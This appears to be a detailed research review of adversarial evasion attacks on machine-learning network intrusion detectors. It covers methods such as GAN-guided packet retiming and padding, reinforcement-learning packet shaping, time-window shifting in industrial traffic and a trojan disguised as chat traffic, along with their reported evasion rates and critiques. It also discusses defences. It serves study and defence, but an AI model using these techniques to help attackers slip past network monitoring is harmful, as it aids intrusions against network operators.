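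Researchers have often tried to preserve an attack's purpose by labelling some features "functional" and leaving them unchanged. IDSGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to generate altered NSL-KDD records, treated time-based features as functional for denial-of-service attacks and content-based features as functional for attacks that seek administrator rights. Alatwi and Morisset report that it still altered two functional features. Even if it had altered none, that would have shown only that certain values stayed the same, not that the attack still worked. elShehaby and Matrawy, citing an earlier survey, say that researchers who alter packets have also generally not evaluated whether the traffic remains malicious.

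### When the detector and the target disagree

The detector and the target may not see the same packets or interpret them in the same way, although the constraints so far assume that they do. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) showed this in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*. A detector that only listens to the network can't be sure that a packet will reach the target, or what the target will do with it. The packet may pass through too many routers and expire, or the target may have run out of memory. Two packets may also contain different data for the same position in the stream, and operating systems differ in which version they keep.

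Ptacek and Newsham call it "insertion" when the detector accepts a packet that the target rejects, so the detector analyzes data that the target never processed. They call it "evasion", in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this field, when the target accepts a packet that the detector rejects. A stricter detector is less open to insertion but more open to evasion, so no single setting is safe. They tested four of the most popular commercial detectors of the time, and all were vulnerable to both.

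Detectors still resolve some overlapping pieces of data differently from operating systems. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (2025) compared detectors with current operating systems, including Suricata and Snort, two widely used open-source detectors. Of 12 sets of reassembly rules in each, nine in Suricata and six in Snort were inconsistent with the operating systems tested. A follow-up, *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), looked at TCP in more detail. With two overlapping pieces, both detectors agreed with the latest versions of Windows, Debian and OpenBSD. With three, every pairing except Snort with Windows disagreed in some cases.

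These studies concern programs that reconstruct the content of a session, often to search it for signatures. A flow-based ML-NIDS doesn't read that content, but it does count packets. If it counts packets that the target ignores, an attacker could in principle add them as padding to change the detector's features without disrupting the session or the attack. That would remove much of the difficulty described above.

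The same disagreement is also a risk for the attacker, who has to predict how both the detector and the target will handle each packet. If the target accepts a packet meant only for the detector, the extra data may corrupt the session. If the detector discards the packet too, the features don't change. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* adds that routers often refuse to forward packets with faulty headers, so many such packets would never reach the detector.

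Unusual packets may also draw attention, particularly from a detector trained to flag unfamiliar traffic. But Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, warn against relying on this, because legitimate networks also produce a fair amount of strange traffic, including inconsistent retransmissions. Flagging every oddity would cause many false positives, and even a correct alarm would only indicate that an attack might be under way. They instead propose a traffic normalizer, a device that rewrites ambiguous incoming traffic before it reaches the detector and the target. They identified more than 70 such corrections and estimated that their software could handle about 100,000 packets a second if built into the operating system's core. On a network with a normalizer, an attack that depends on ambiguity would not meet the requirement that Pierazzi and colleagues call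 robustness to preprocessing.

### Do the constraints remove the threat?

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley et al., 2020) argues that evasion remains feasible despite this long list of requirements. The study tested whether the rules that network data must follow make them safer than images, and concluded that the rules gave no protection.

Their method treats the transport protocol as the feature that limits all others. For each protocol, it records which other features occur with it in the training data. On NSL-KDD, with every category turned into its own yes/no feature, this leaves 112 features available to TCP flows, 27 to UDP flows and 29 to flows of ICMP, the protocol for network error messages. An adapted version of JSMA then changes one influential feature at a time and repairs any conflict. For example, if it changes the service in a UDP record to FTP, a file-transfer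 service that runs over TCP, it also switches the record to TCP and sets every feature that TCP flows never use to zero.

Against one of the NSL-KDD models, this attack succeeded on about 99% or more of the records in every attack class while changing roughly four features per record. The model was weak even on unaltered traffic, labelling 2,532 of the 6,416 attack records in that test as benign. The researchers tested the attack on only the remaining 3,884.

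The most common edits changed the service to IRC and raised a count of accessed files, because records with those values were mostly benign in the dataset. Such a record may obey the protocol rules, but an intruder guessing passwords on a login server can't switch to a chat service and continue that attack. The edits preserve some of the validity that Vitorino and colleagues ask for, but give little evidence of coherence.

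Sheatsley and co-authors anticipated this objection. They point out that success is hard to define for some attacks, such as a scan, where it depends on whether the information was useful, and that nobody can faithfully rebuild the network behind an old dataset. They therefore froze random sets of features instead of trying to identify the ones an attack needs. They reasoned that if evasion still works with almost any set frozen, freezing the right set wouldn't stop it either.

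The experiment used the 317 attack records that the model classified correctly with the most confidence, which made the test harder for the attacker. The researchers tried 55,723 combinations of frozen features, for a total of more than 17 million attempts. Success began to fall noticeably once the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features. With five features, the success rate was slightly under 50%.

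That is a striking result about the model, but a random choice of features doesn't represent what an attacker controls. If an intruder could influence 20 of the 41 features, five picked at random would all be among those 20 only about 2% of the time. In the other 98% of cases, the experiment would change at least one feature that a real intruder couldn't, such as the amount of data the victim sent back.

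Random freezing also treats all features alike, whereas an attack's purpose tends to fix the features that give it away. A flood needs a high rate, which a model is likely to have learned to detect, so freezing that feature would probably hurt the attacker more than freezing five at random. But a real attacker would change the most useful features available. In some of the paper's other tests, changing just three well-chosen features caused more than 80% of the inputs to be misclassified. The 50% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a real intruder, and the experiment can't establish which.

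The experiment also edited only NSL-KDD records and produced no packets. Its rules, like the filter that Grini and colleagues used, ignored the arithmetic relationships between features. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (2024) makes a similar criticism, that the experiment modeled a small subset of the real constraints and left out side-effect features. The experiment still supports the narrower claim that simple protocol rules like these don't protect a fragile model, and that a defender shouldn't assume an attacker needs to control most of the features.

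A year later, Sheatsley and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that constrained domains are naturally more robust than images. The conclusions differ largely because Sheatsley and colleagues used a richer set of rules. They learned 5,330 constraints from a version of NSL-KDD reduced to 11 features. One requires a rejected connection to carry zero bytes, which follows from how the dataset counts bytes. Another reflects that failed connections to a particular service were spread over many destinations in the data. That pattern came almost entirely from recorded probe attacks, so it describes how those attackers behaved rather than how networks must work. When they learned rules from the training records alone, 1.7% of the unaltered test records violated them.

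The evidence for robustness is also weaker for networks than the headline figures suggest. The 34% gain in accuracy came from the phishing data. On both datasets, once a standard gradient algorithm had taken more than ten steps, at least 60% of its examples broke the rules. But Sheatsley and colleagues designed an algorithm that changes one feature at a time, and after ten steps no more than 10% of its examples were invalid. Their repair program could fix nearly all of those. An example that obeys the rules may not still fool the model, but the comparison suggests that the rules mainly obstruct algorithms that ignore them. The accuracy figures also count any example still invalid after repair as correctly classified, although a real attacker could try again.

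To preserve an attack's purpose, the 2021 study keeps every feature within the range observed for that class of attack. A denial-of-service record, for example, must keep a packet rate seen in other denial-of-service records. This rule excludes some attacks that would work, such as a flood divided among so many machines that each one sends slowly. It may also admit attacks that would fail, because each value can be normal for its class while the combination achieves nothing. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that the direct way to confirm a flow is still malicious is to replay it and observe what it does, which is impossible with NSL-KDD's records alone.

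## Can recorded attack traffic be rewritten so that a detector misses it?

Unlike NSL-KDD's records, a packet capture lets researchers change the packets, run the feature extractor on the result, and send the altered traffic over a network to see whether the attack still works. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) did all three in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*. Their method first appeared as a preprint in 2020, and researchers contrast their own work with it in several later papers.

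Hashemi, Cusack and Keller had already proposed a traffic-space attack in *Towards Evaluation of NIDSs in Adversarial Setting* (2019), but their attacker needed full knowledge of the detector. Han and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see the model or its classifications, and who can alter only traffic from machines the attacker controls. This attacker does need a sample of benign traffic and, in the main experiments, also knows which features the detector computes. That last assumption is reasonable for detectors whose designers have published the features.

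### A target vector, then packets that approach it

Let t be the original attack traffic and t̂ an altered version of it. The attacker has a feature extractor E′ and a surrogate model C′, which gives more suspicious vectors a higher score. Han and colleagues start from this problem:

minimize C′(E′(t̂)) + λL*(t̂, t), with t̂ in M(t).

M(t) is the set of versions of the traffic that the attacker can produce without breaking the attack, L* is the penalty for the changes, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

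Even a short attack has far too many possible versions to try them all, and the extractor provides no derivative to guide the search. Han and colleagues therefore split the problem in two. The first step ignores packets and looks for a target vector f*, the vector closest to the attack's own that the surrogate would label benign:

f* = argmin L(f, E′(t)), with C′(f) < h.

Here argmin means the f with the smallest value, L is the distance between two vectors, and h is the alarm threshold. The second step searches for permitted traffic whose features come as close as possible to the target:

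t̂ = argmin L(E′(t̂), f*), with t̂ in M(t).

The target may be a feature vector that no traffic could produce. This does no harm because the second step works with packets, so every vector it produces corresponds to actual traffic. As in the projection that Pierazzi and colleagues describe, success depends on how much evasion the attacker loses in moving from the target to the nearest traffic they can produce.

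A generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other, produces the targets. The generator G takes an attack's feature vector f and some random noise z, and outputs an altered vector. The discriminator D estimates how likely a vector is to have come from the generator and not from benign traffic. Training adjusts the generator to lower the average of

log D(G(f, z)) + L(f, G(f, z)).

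The first term pushes the output towards benign traffic, and the second keeps it close to the original attack. The trained discriminator also serves as the surrogate model C′, so the attacker never needs to query the real detector.

For the second step, Han and colleagues use particle swarm optimization, a search method that needs no derivatives. Each "particle" is one candidate version of the traffic, written as a list of numbers from which a program can rebuild the packets. In every round, the program rebuilds each candidate, extracts its features and measures their distance from the targets. It then moves each candidate x according to a velocity v:

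v ← ωv + r₁c₁(b − x) + r₂c₂(g − x), then x ← x + v.

The first term keeps the candidate moving in its previous direction. The second pulls it towards b, the best version it has reached, and the third pulls it towards g, the best version any candidate has reached. The weights ω, c₁ and c₂ are fixed, and r₁ and r₂ are random. After several rounds, g is used as the altered attack.

The search can change the timing of the original packets and add new ones, but it never deletes or reorders the originals. The added packets must not disrupt the session or prompt a reply from the victim, so they resemble the padding discussed earlier, which a detector counts but the target ignores.

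Two budgets limit the changes. The lower one allows one added packet for every five originals and up to twice the original duration. The higher one allows one added packet for every two originals and up to five times the original duration. In the earlier example, the attacker needed four extra packets to bring the mean length below 300 bytes. The lower budget would permit only two, which would bring the mean to 340 bytes, and the higher would permit five, which would bring it to 280.

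Choosing a nearby target is supposed to save the attacker time and packets. To check this, Han and colleagues altered botnet traffic to approach many randomly chosen targets, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a target's distance and the overhead of approaching it. But they counted only attempts that covered more than 70% of the distance, so the correlation doesn't describe targets that the search failed to approach.

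### How much of the traffic evaded detection

Han and colleagues tested the method on six sets of traffic, three from Kitsune's camera network and three from CIC-IDS2017. These are the evasion rates against Kitsune at the higher budget, counting only the attack's original packets:

| Attack | Attacker knows all features | Knows half | Knows none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet (malware scanning for devices to infect) | 99.4% | 98.8% | 83.5% |
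| Fuzzing (sending unexpected input to find flaws) | 98.7% | 98.6% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 72.7% | 35.6% |
| SSDP flood (denial of service) | 78.5% | 68.8% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.5% |
| DDoS (a flood from many machines) | 55.9% | 41.2% | 33.1% |

DDoS traffic was the hardest to disguise because its original anomaly scores were many orders of magnitude higher than those of the other attacks. The changes lowered the DDoS scores by more than 99.99% on average, but almost half of the packets that Kitsune had caught still exceeded the threshold.

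An attacker who knew none of Kitsune's features used other common ones instead. These also describe sizes, counts and timings, so changes to the traffic that shift one set tend to shift the other. The port scan lost the most from this substitution, falling from 98% to 36%. The attacker still had an advantage, because the benign traffic used to make the targets came from the same datasets as the test traffic. An outsider might have to use traffic from a different network.

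The evasion rates count packets, so they don't show whether a whole attack would go unnoticed. Kitsune originally caught about 92% of the 8,079 malicious packets in the botnet set, or roughly 7,400. At an evasion rate of 99.4%, it would still flag about 43. By the estimate in the first section, one of Kitsune's cameras sets off a false alarm every three to five seconds, so 43 alerts from one machine within a few seconds might stand out. They might also appear to the operator as a single event.

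The added packets did little to reveal the attack. When alerts on them were also counted, the evasion rate fell by less than three percentage points in most cases.

Some of the success had little to do with machine learning. Randomly spreading out the packets let 63% of the botnet's packets evade Kitsune, but only 14% of the DDoS packets. The white-box method of Hashemi and colleagues reached 95% for the botnet and 53% for DDoS. It did slightly worse than the new method despite using the detector's own scores, so these figures probably depend as much on the quality of each search as on the detector. Han and colleagues used standard settings for the generative network and the swarm, so a better search might raise the 56% for DDoS without any change to the budget.

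Kitsune was also unusually easy to evade. Han and colleagues tried six types of model on CICFlowMeter's flow features. For botnet traffic, the evasion rates were 31% to 41% for five of the models and 85% for the sixth, a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a single boundary. For DDoS traffic, the rates ranged from 26% to 50%.

The choice of features made a large difference even when the model stayed the same. Kitsune's autoencoders missed 99% of the altered botnet traffic with Kitsune's packet-level features, but 39% with flow features. Han and colleagues suggest that one reason for Kitsune's weakness is that it divides its features among many small autoencoders. The 10% of features that the attack exploited most were spread across more than half of these autoencoders. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same autoencoders were much harder to evade with flow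 features.

### Whether the rewritten attacks still worked

To check that the changes hadn't disabled the attacks, Han and colleagues built test networks from virtual machines and containers, modelled on the networks in the datasets. They replayed the original and altered traffic there and compared the results:

| Attack | Effect on the target | Activity | Time or bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet | 8 open devices found both times | 8,500 scans both times | 0.8 s became 2.4 s |
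| Port scan | 3 open ports found both times | 4,810 scans both times | 6.6 s became 26.9 s |
| Password guessing | Not measured | 60 guesses both times | 2.8 s became 11.3 s |
| Fuzzing | Not measured | Unchanged | 3.8 s became 2.9 s |
| SSDP flood | Not measured | Reduced | Bandwidth fell by 39% |
| DDoS | Not measured | Reduced | Bandwidth fell by 36% |

They conclude that the effect stayed the same in all six cases, but they could observe it in only two. For password guessing they didn't know the real password, and for the other three they lacked details of the target. The conclusion is still safe for password guessing, since a server that receives the same guesses should give the same answers. It is weaker for the floods, because the altered DDoS traffic delivered 68 megabits per second instead of 107. A server that fails at 100 would have survived it. The attacker would need about 57%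 more machines to restore the original bandwidth.

The study also tested evasion and replay separately. It measured evasion by running detectors on edited captures, and it used the replay to measure what the traffic did to its targets. The two experiments may have used different portions of the traffic, since the replayed port scan contained 4,810 scans and the evasion test set had only 2,569 malicious port-scan packets. The study therefore shows that rewritten traffic can evade a detector and that rewritten traffic can still work as an attack, but not that a single transmission did both.

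Network delay is one reason a rewritten attack might evade the detector in a recording but not on a live network. The altered botnet scan sent a probe about every 0.28 milliseconds, and delays on an ordinary network can easily vary by that much. But Kitsune's shortest time window is 100 milliseconds, so small timing errors may average out before they reach the model. Only a test with the detector running on the receiving network could confirm that.

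The method also works offline, because the search needs a complete recording before it can begin. Han and colleagues think this is easy to fix because the attacker can replay the altered recording. In *TANTRA* (2021), Sharon, Berend and colleagues object that an attacker who prepares everything in advance can't adjust to the target's responses or delays. This matters little for a flood or a simple scan, where the next packet rarely depends on the last reply. It matters much more for an intruder who logs in, looks around and decides what to do next. No complete recording of that session exists until it is over, and attackers normally run tools rather than edit recordings of the tools' traffic.

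Han and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. First, other people's traffic can disturb features that combine everything sent to one destination, though Kitsune has no features based on the destination alone. Second, the original packets keep their content, so a detector that reads content could still recognize the attack. The researchers suggest disguising the content with an older technique, but did not test the two methods together.

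### Removing the features that give way

The same procedure can help a defender find a detector's weak points. Han and colleagues ran their own attack against Kitsune and scored each feature by how far the altered traffic had moved it towards the benign target. Features that moved a long way in successful attacks scored lower. The researchers then removed the lowest-scoring fifth and retrained the model on the rest.

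This reduced the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct, changed by no more than about 5%. Retraining the model on correctly labelled adversarial vectors helped less and gave unstable results. Han and colleagues reason that such training makes good targets harder to find but leaves the exploitable features in place.

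The scores apply to an attacker who retimes packets and adds new ones. An attacker who alters traffic differently, for instance by sending the same data in fewer, larger packets, might change features that this defence treats as safe. Removing features can also make a detector miss new attacks without lowering its F1 on a familiar dataset, because a feature that helps little against known attacks may be needed to detect a new one.

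### Later methods

Later studies differ in whether they build packets. In *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations* (April 2026), Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues edited recorded traffic from a protocol that controls industrial equipment. *PLAA* assembles a description of each packet but not the packet itself. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026), Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues edited the flow records of household and industrial devices. In *Sneaking Through Security* (2022), Tan, Zhong and colleagues set out to alter packets while a connection is in progress.

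| Method | What it changes | What the attacker needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Timing; added packets | Benign traffic, and ideally the list of features | Packets, also replayed |
| Galli and colleagues | Timing; padding | Control of one device | Packets in a capture |
| *PLAA* | Size, timing and flags of each packet | The detector's output | Features only |
| Debicha and colleagues | Duration, packet count, byte count | Similar traffic to train a surrogate | Features only |
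| *Sneaking Through Security* | Outgoing packets of a live flow | Probably the detector's verdicts | Packets |

### Industrial traffic

Modbus TCP carries commands and measurements between control-room computers and field devices such as pump or valve controllers. The control-room computers poll the devices on a fixed schedule, so normal traffic is very regular. The protocol has no authentication or encryption, so any machine with access to the network can send commands.

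Galli and colleagues used recordings from a simulated electrical substation in which the attacker controlled an external device, an operator's console or a field device. For each of these attacker positions, they trained three detectors built from decision trees on CICFlowMeter's features. They then delayed the attacker's packets, padded them, or did both, without modelling the detector or aiming for a particular feature vector. The table gives the range of detection rates across the three detectors.

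| Change | External device | Operator's console | Field device |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 100% | 78–84% | 91–95% |
| Random delay | about 100% | 21–29% | 16–26% |
| Longest permitted delay | about 100% | 18–27% | 0–2% |
| Padding on half the packets | 37–52% | 36–70% | 36–41% |
| Padding on all packets | 0–34% | 42–79% | 0–11% |
| Delay and padding | 0–25% | 20–82% | 27–62% |

Detection fell below 50% in 31 of the 45 combinations of position, detector and change. Larger changes did not always evade detection better. With the field device, one detector caught 2% of the delayed flows and 11% of the padded ones, but 62% of those with both changes. Galli and colleagues suggest that detection stayed high for some combined changes because they resemble the normal variation in legitimate traffic, but that resemblance would make the flows harder to detect. More likely, the two changes together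 produced feature values that the trees had learned to associate with attacks. Any attacker who can't see the detector's response runs this risk.

The edits meet several of the constraints from the previous section, because they keep packets in order, update the length fields and stay within the protocol's maximum message size. But no device received the altered messages. A strict controller compares the byte count stated in a write command with the number of values to be written, and might reject a padded command in which the two no longer match.

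The delays raise a more basic problem. The program moves a malicious packet to some point before the next packet in the recording but leaves other machines' packets at their recorded times. A delayed request may therefore appear just before its reply, as though the device had answered almost instantly, whereas on a real network the reply would also come later. The program also chooses each delay using the time of the next packet, which a live attacker would have to guess. Modbus polling is regular enough that the guess might be good, especially from a compromised field device, but the detection rates come from captures in which the program knew the exact time.

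### Features without packets

*PLAA* (packet-level adversarial attacks) builds a flow one packet at a time. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with numerical rewards) chooses each packet's header length, content length, flags and the pause before it. Another program recomputes the flow's features after each choice. The reward rises when the detector's output moves towards "benign" and falls when the traffic rate or packet sizes move away from those of the original attack.

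The features of a flow built this way cannot contradict each other, because they all come from the same list of packets. The evasion rate ranged from 87% to 97% across five types of attack and six models.

There is less evidence that the attacks would work. The paper lists a high rate as a requirement for password-guessing attacks, but the altered flows that evaded detection differed from the originals in rate by 40% to 76% on average, and no server received the guesses. The paper also measures realism by similarity to the original traffic, which contradicts its own argument about protocol compliance.

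The attacker also has to see the detector's output many times during training, which an outsider could rarely do. One of the five attack types comes from NSL-KDD, whose records contain no packets to rebuild. According to the paper's own conclusion, the evaluation relied heavily on datasets.

Debicha and colleagues built on Adv-Bot, their earlier attack on botnet detectors, and worked with even fewer features. Their attacker directly controls three: the duration of a flow, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes sent. Totals and rates follow from these, and the victim's replies stay fixed. The method moves a malicious flow x₀ towards M_b, the average of the benign flows, in up to ten steps. At step t it sets each chosen feature f to

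x_t(f) = Project[x₀(f) + ε_t · sign(M_b(f) − x₀(f))], where ε_t = c · t · ‖M_b − x₀‖.

The sign gives the direction, the step size grows with t, and c is a small constant. "Project" moves any value outside its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. At each step the program tries all seven combinations of the three features and stops as soon as a surrogate model labels the flow benign.

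For each of two datasets, the attacker trained the surrogate on one half and the defender trained the real detector on the other. Detection rates were above 90% before the flows were altered. The four types of detector caught on average 49% to 64% of the altered flows, but results varied widely by type of attack. One detector's rate for DDoS fell from 100% to 14% on one dataset and from 96% to 38% on the other. Both halves of each dataset came from the same test network, which makes a surrogate more accurate than one trained on traffic from elsewhere.

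The paper calls the results adversarial traffic and explains how an attacker might delay, pad or add packets, but the experiment edited flow records rather than packets. Some of the changes still look easy to make. Altering the duration alone was often enough to evade detection, particularly for denial-of-service attacks, and the average change was around a second or less. An attacker could lengthen a flow by that much with a pause.

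The pause might not work against a detector that uses different features. The detectors in this experiment used only 13, with no statistics on the gaps between packets. CICFlowMeter would also record the pause as a longer maximum gap and a larger standard deviation of the gaps, and either could reveal the attack. Other changes are harder to carry out. When an attack sends more packets than the average benign flow, the method lowers the count, so an attacker would have to leave out packets that the attack may need.

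### Deciding while the connection is open

An attacker on a live connection has to choose each packet before knowing how the flow will end. The final duration, the mean packet length and the number of replies all depend on what happens later, and the attacker can't recall packets already sent. Han and colleagues' method avoids this problem by starting from a finished recording.

*Sneaking Through Security* uses a Kalman filter to estimate the feature values of the flow in progress, according to Ennaji and colleagues. The filter predicts these values and corrects its prediction whenever a new measurement arrives. A reinforcement-learning program then chooses among a fixed set of small changes to the outgoing packets. The method achieved an evasion rate of at least 64.2% on most of the classifiers tested.

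This is lower than the best figures for edited recordings, but changing live traffic is harder. A search through a finished recording can revise the first packet after reaching the last one, while a program on a live connection has one chance at each packet and must work with whatever the server sends back. Ennaji and colleagues infer that the program learns from the classifier's decisions. If so, an attacker would still need the detector's output, or a good substitute for it, during training.

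## Have altered attacks been run on live networks?

A few researchers have run altered attacks between working machines instead of editing recorded traffic. *Bringing a GAN to a Knife-Fight* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2018) reports the most complete of these experiments. Rigaki and Garcia ran real malware while a blocking system inspected its traffic, and they checked that the malware still received its commands. Most other studies stopped before this stage.

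### Four kinds of test

| Test | What a success can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers edit a capture and feed it to a model | Some set of packets produces features that the model mislabels | Whether any machine would accept the packets |
| Researchers replay the edited capture over a network | Equipment carries the packets, and simple probes still get answers | Whether a connection that depends on replies would survive |
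| Researchers change the attack, run it against a real target and classify the recorded traffic afterwards | The session survives and the attack reaches its goal | Whether a detector working at the time would have stopped it |
| Researchers run the altered attack with the detector switched on and check the goal | One and the same run evaded the detector and worked | Whether it would evade other detectors on other networks |

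Tests that edit feature vectors directly rank below all four. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Espindola, Santin and colleagues point out that the success rate in such a test applies to an attacker who has access to the vector, and does not by itself show that the whole system has a weakness.

An attack can do better or worse against a live detector than in an offline test. If an attack has 200 flows, an offline test counts all of them, although a live system that blocked the third might have prevented the rest. A detector on a busy link may also lose packets, and would then compute different features from those in a complete recording.

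### Why a replay is not a session

A replay program sends recorded packets without reading the replies. With TCP, this normally fails at the third packet. Each side of a new connection picks a starting number for its bytes, and the other side has to acknowledge it by sending back that number plus one. If the server in the recording started at 5,000, the recorded client acknowledges 5,001. During the replay, the server picks a new number, such as 91,000, and expects 91,001. It rejects the replayed packet, which still contains 5,001, and never passes the later data to its application.

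The replaying machine may also break the connection, because its operating system receives a reply to a connection that none of its programs opened. If the recorded traffic was encrypted, the server couldn't decrypt it, because the two sides agree on new keys for each session.

A detector that passively monitors traffic may still record a normal-looking flow, particularly if someone replays both sides of the connection. The flow's features are then realistic, even though no server has processed the attack.

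Replay works better when each packet can work independently of the others. A port scan needs only the first reply to each probe, so Han and colleagues could use replay to confirm that their altered scan still found open ports. Replay is less suited to password guessing, because the server won't read a guess without a working connection.

Simidžioski ran into these limits in a 2021 master's thesis at Delft, *Adversarial Traffic Modifications for the Network Intrusion Detection Domain*. Simidžioski altered packets from CIC-IDS2017 and from CTU-13, a set of botnet recordings. The thesis used an iterative version of FGSM, with a penalty for breaking protocol rules, to compute new header values, and a program wrote them into the packets.

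On CIC-IDS2017, the chosen values fooled five packet classifiers 93% to 100% of the time when Simidžioski entered them directly as features, but 65% to 94% of the time when they were written into packets. Rounding and the fields that the program couldn't change may each explain part of the drop. Of the five classifiers that used whole flows, the altered packets fooled four at least 60% of the time. They never fooled the fifth, which relied heavily on the TCP reset flag, which an attacker can't set without ending the connection.

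Simidžioski then replayed the captures and examined them with a packet analyser. The replay lost only 0.002% of the CIC-IDS2017 packets, but Simidžioski cautions that a replay program may appear to deliver packets that a real network would reject. The analyser attached warnings to 24% of the packets, up from 6% before the edits. Most of the warnings were for packets that were out of order, resent or missing, which Simidžioski attributes to the altered ports, flags and lengths. Because addresses and ports together identify a TCP connection, a packet with a new port no longer belongs to its original connection. Simidžioski acknowledges not having shown that the scans and botnets still worked.

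### Recordings from real equipment

A dataset may come from physical equipment even though nobody ran the altered attack on that equipment. *Penetrating the Power Grid* (Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek) used public data from a power-system testbed with two generators and four relays, each controlling a circuit breaker. Applying FGSM and JSMA to the data lowered the performance of three classifiers.

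Of the 128 features in this dataset, 116 are electrical measurements such as voltages, currents and phase angles. To produce the altered values, an attacker would have to falsify what the measuring devices report. Mutua and colleagues consider an insider with administrative access, who might be able to do that. But the false readings would also have to be consistent with one another, and the attack, such as a command that opens a breaker, would still have to work. The researchers note that deceiving a model doesn't guarantee a successful attack on a real network.

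Ennaji and colleagues come closer to real traffic with their phantom-state attack. Their detectors divide industrial traffic into two-second windows and compute five features for each, such as the packet count and the average gap. The attacker shifts packets across window boundaries, which changes the features on both sides.

The study used recordings from two testbeds, one with 40 devices. The original attacks ran on that equipment, but the phantom-state attack only changed timestamps in the recordings, so no device received a delayed packet. A program then recomputed the features.

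Results varied widely by type of attack. With shifts of up to one second, the attack success rate was 85% to 96% for distributed denial of service in one dataset and practically zero for the same category in the other. The shifts worked on slow, Slowloris-style attacks, which had few packets in each window.

Some of this success came from windows that the shifts had emptied. An empty window produces no record, and the headline figure includes it as an evasion. The packets have only moved to a neighbouring window, where the detector may still flag them. An operator would see fewer alerts but might still see some.

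The published procedure may also put packets in an order that a live program couldn't produce. It moves each packet towards the nearest boundary, so a packet at 1.9 seconds can move past the two-second mark while one at 2.1 seconds moves back before it. This reverses their order, although the paper states that the order stays the same. If the packet at 2.1 seconds was a reply to something the server sent between the two, the attacker couldn't have sent it early. Ennaji and colleagues also tested a version that only delays packets, which is easier to carry out.

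A live version seems feasible for slow attacks, since an extra second rarely matters to a connection meant to sit idle. The attacker would have to estimate when the windows begin, and network delay could push a packet back over a boundary. Larger shifts are also easier to detect. In one category, a set of four timing checks missed 84% of the altered traffic at the smallest limit on shifts, but only 34% at the largest.

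According to Ennaji and colleagues, Erba et al. (2020) concealed attacks in real time on an industrial testbed by falsifying sensor readings. The result therefore concerns detectors that model the physical process, not those that classify network traffic.

### Real exploits over a disturbed connection

In *Improving Network Intrusion Detection Classifiers by Non-payload-Based Exploit-Independent Obfuscations*, Homoliak, Teknös and colleagues (2018) ran real attacks in a virtual network against six outdated services, including two databases, a web application server and a file-sharing service. Each successful attack opened a remote shell, through which a simulated intruder issued about ten commands, for example to list directories and read files.

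They disturbed the connection without changing the exploits. Their tool delayed, dropped, damaged, duplicated or reordered packets, or limited packet size so that the data travelled in smaller pieces. The TCP software running at both ends resent missing data and put it back in order. No software repairs the session this way when someone edits a recorded capture.

Homoliak and colleagues discarded any combination of disturbances that made an attack fail. The altered attacks in their results therefore worked, but the detection figures don't reflect how many attempts an intruder would lose. They recorded the traffic and classified it afterwards, using models trained only on unaltered attacks and legitimate traffic:

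| Classifier | Unaltered attacks detected | Altered attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 97.5% | 81.8% |
| Logistic regression | 71.0% | 63.2% |
| Naive Bayes with kernels | 98.2% | 52.3% |
| Decision tree | 95.7% | 36.6% |
| Support vector machine | 82.7% | 15.9% |

The simplest naive Bayes model held up best, but it also flagged 8% of legitimate connections, far too many for practical use.

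These drops are large, given that nobody had optimized the disturbances against the classifiers. The training data probably explain part of the drops. The attacks came from a quiet virtual network, while much of the legitimate traffic came from a real campus network. A classifier could have learned to associate smooth, loss-free connections with attacks. Any disturbance would then make an attack look more like campus traffic. The researchers removed features that could identify the laboratory machines, such as addresses, but network conditions also affect timings and packet counts.

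Their analysis of the web application server fits this explanation. Unaltered attacks on it varied little in features such as the spread of packet sizes. The disturbances added variation, which made many of the attacks resemble legitimate traffic. Attacks sent over the internet would be subject to some delay and packet loss anyway, so these classifiers might also miss unaltered attacks.

Adding some of the altered attacks to the training data and reselecting the features raised detection of all attacks to between 97.5% and 99.5%. The classifiers also performed well on most kinds of disturbance they had not been trained on. The exception was smaller packets, where detection averaged 81%, probably because many of the features depended on packet length.

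Attacks on three of the services began with password guessing, which the study labelled as legitimate because each guess looked like an ordinary failed login. This labelling makes the attacks look stealthier than they were, because a system that counted failed logins might have caught the intruder before the exploit began.

### Malware facing a live blocker

Rigaki and Garcia infected a Windows machine in their university laboratory with Flu, an open-source remote-access trojan that fetches commands from a server. The server ran in Amazon's cloud. All traffic between the infected machine and the internet passed through a router running Stratosphere Linux IPS, which detects and blocks malicious traffic.

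Stratosphere describes each flow by its duration, size and regularity. It turns a series of flows into a sequence of states and calculates the probability that the sequence matches a stored profile. Rigaki and Garcia configured it to allow only traffic that resembled Facebook chat.

The researchers recorded two people chatting for about a day, which gave them 217 flows, and trained a generative adversarial network on these. The network then generated the size and duration of the trojan's next flow and the wait before the following one. They rewrote the trojan to match these values by padding its requests, holding connections open and pausing between flows.

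The blocker made a decision every five minutes if it had more than three flows to analyze. Otherwise, it let the traffic pass. The table shows the share of decisions by how long the network had trained, with the remainder in the last column.

| Rounds of training | Blocked | Examined and allowed | Too few flows to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| 100 | 17% | 67% | 16% |
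| 200 | 3% | 68% | 29% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 61% | 39% |
| 400 | 0% | 63% | 37% |

Taken at face value, the top row means that the blocker never acted against the trojan, even before training, because the trojan sent too little traffic. The absence of blocking is therefore weak evidence that the imitation worked. The share of periods in which the blocker examined the traffic and allowed it is better evidence. It rose from 17% after 50 rounds to more than 60%.

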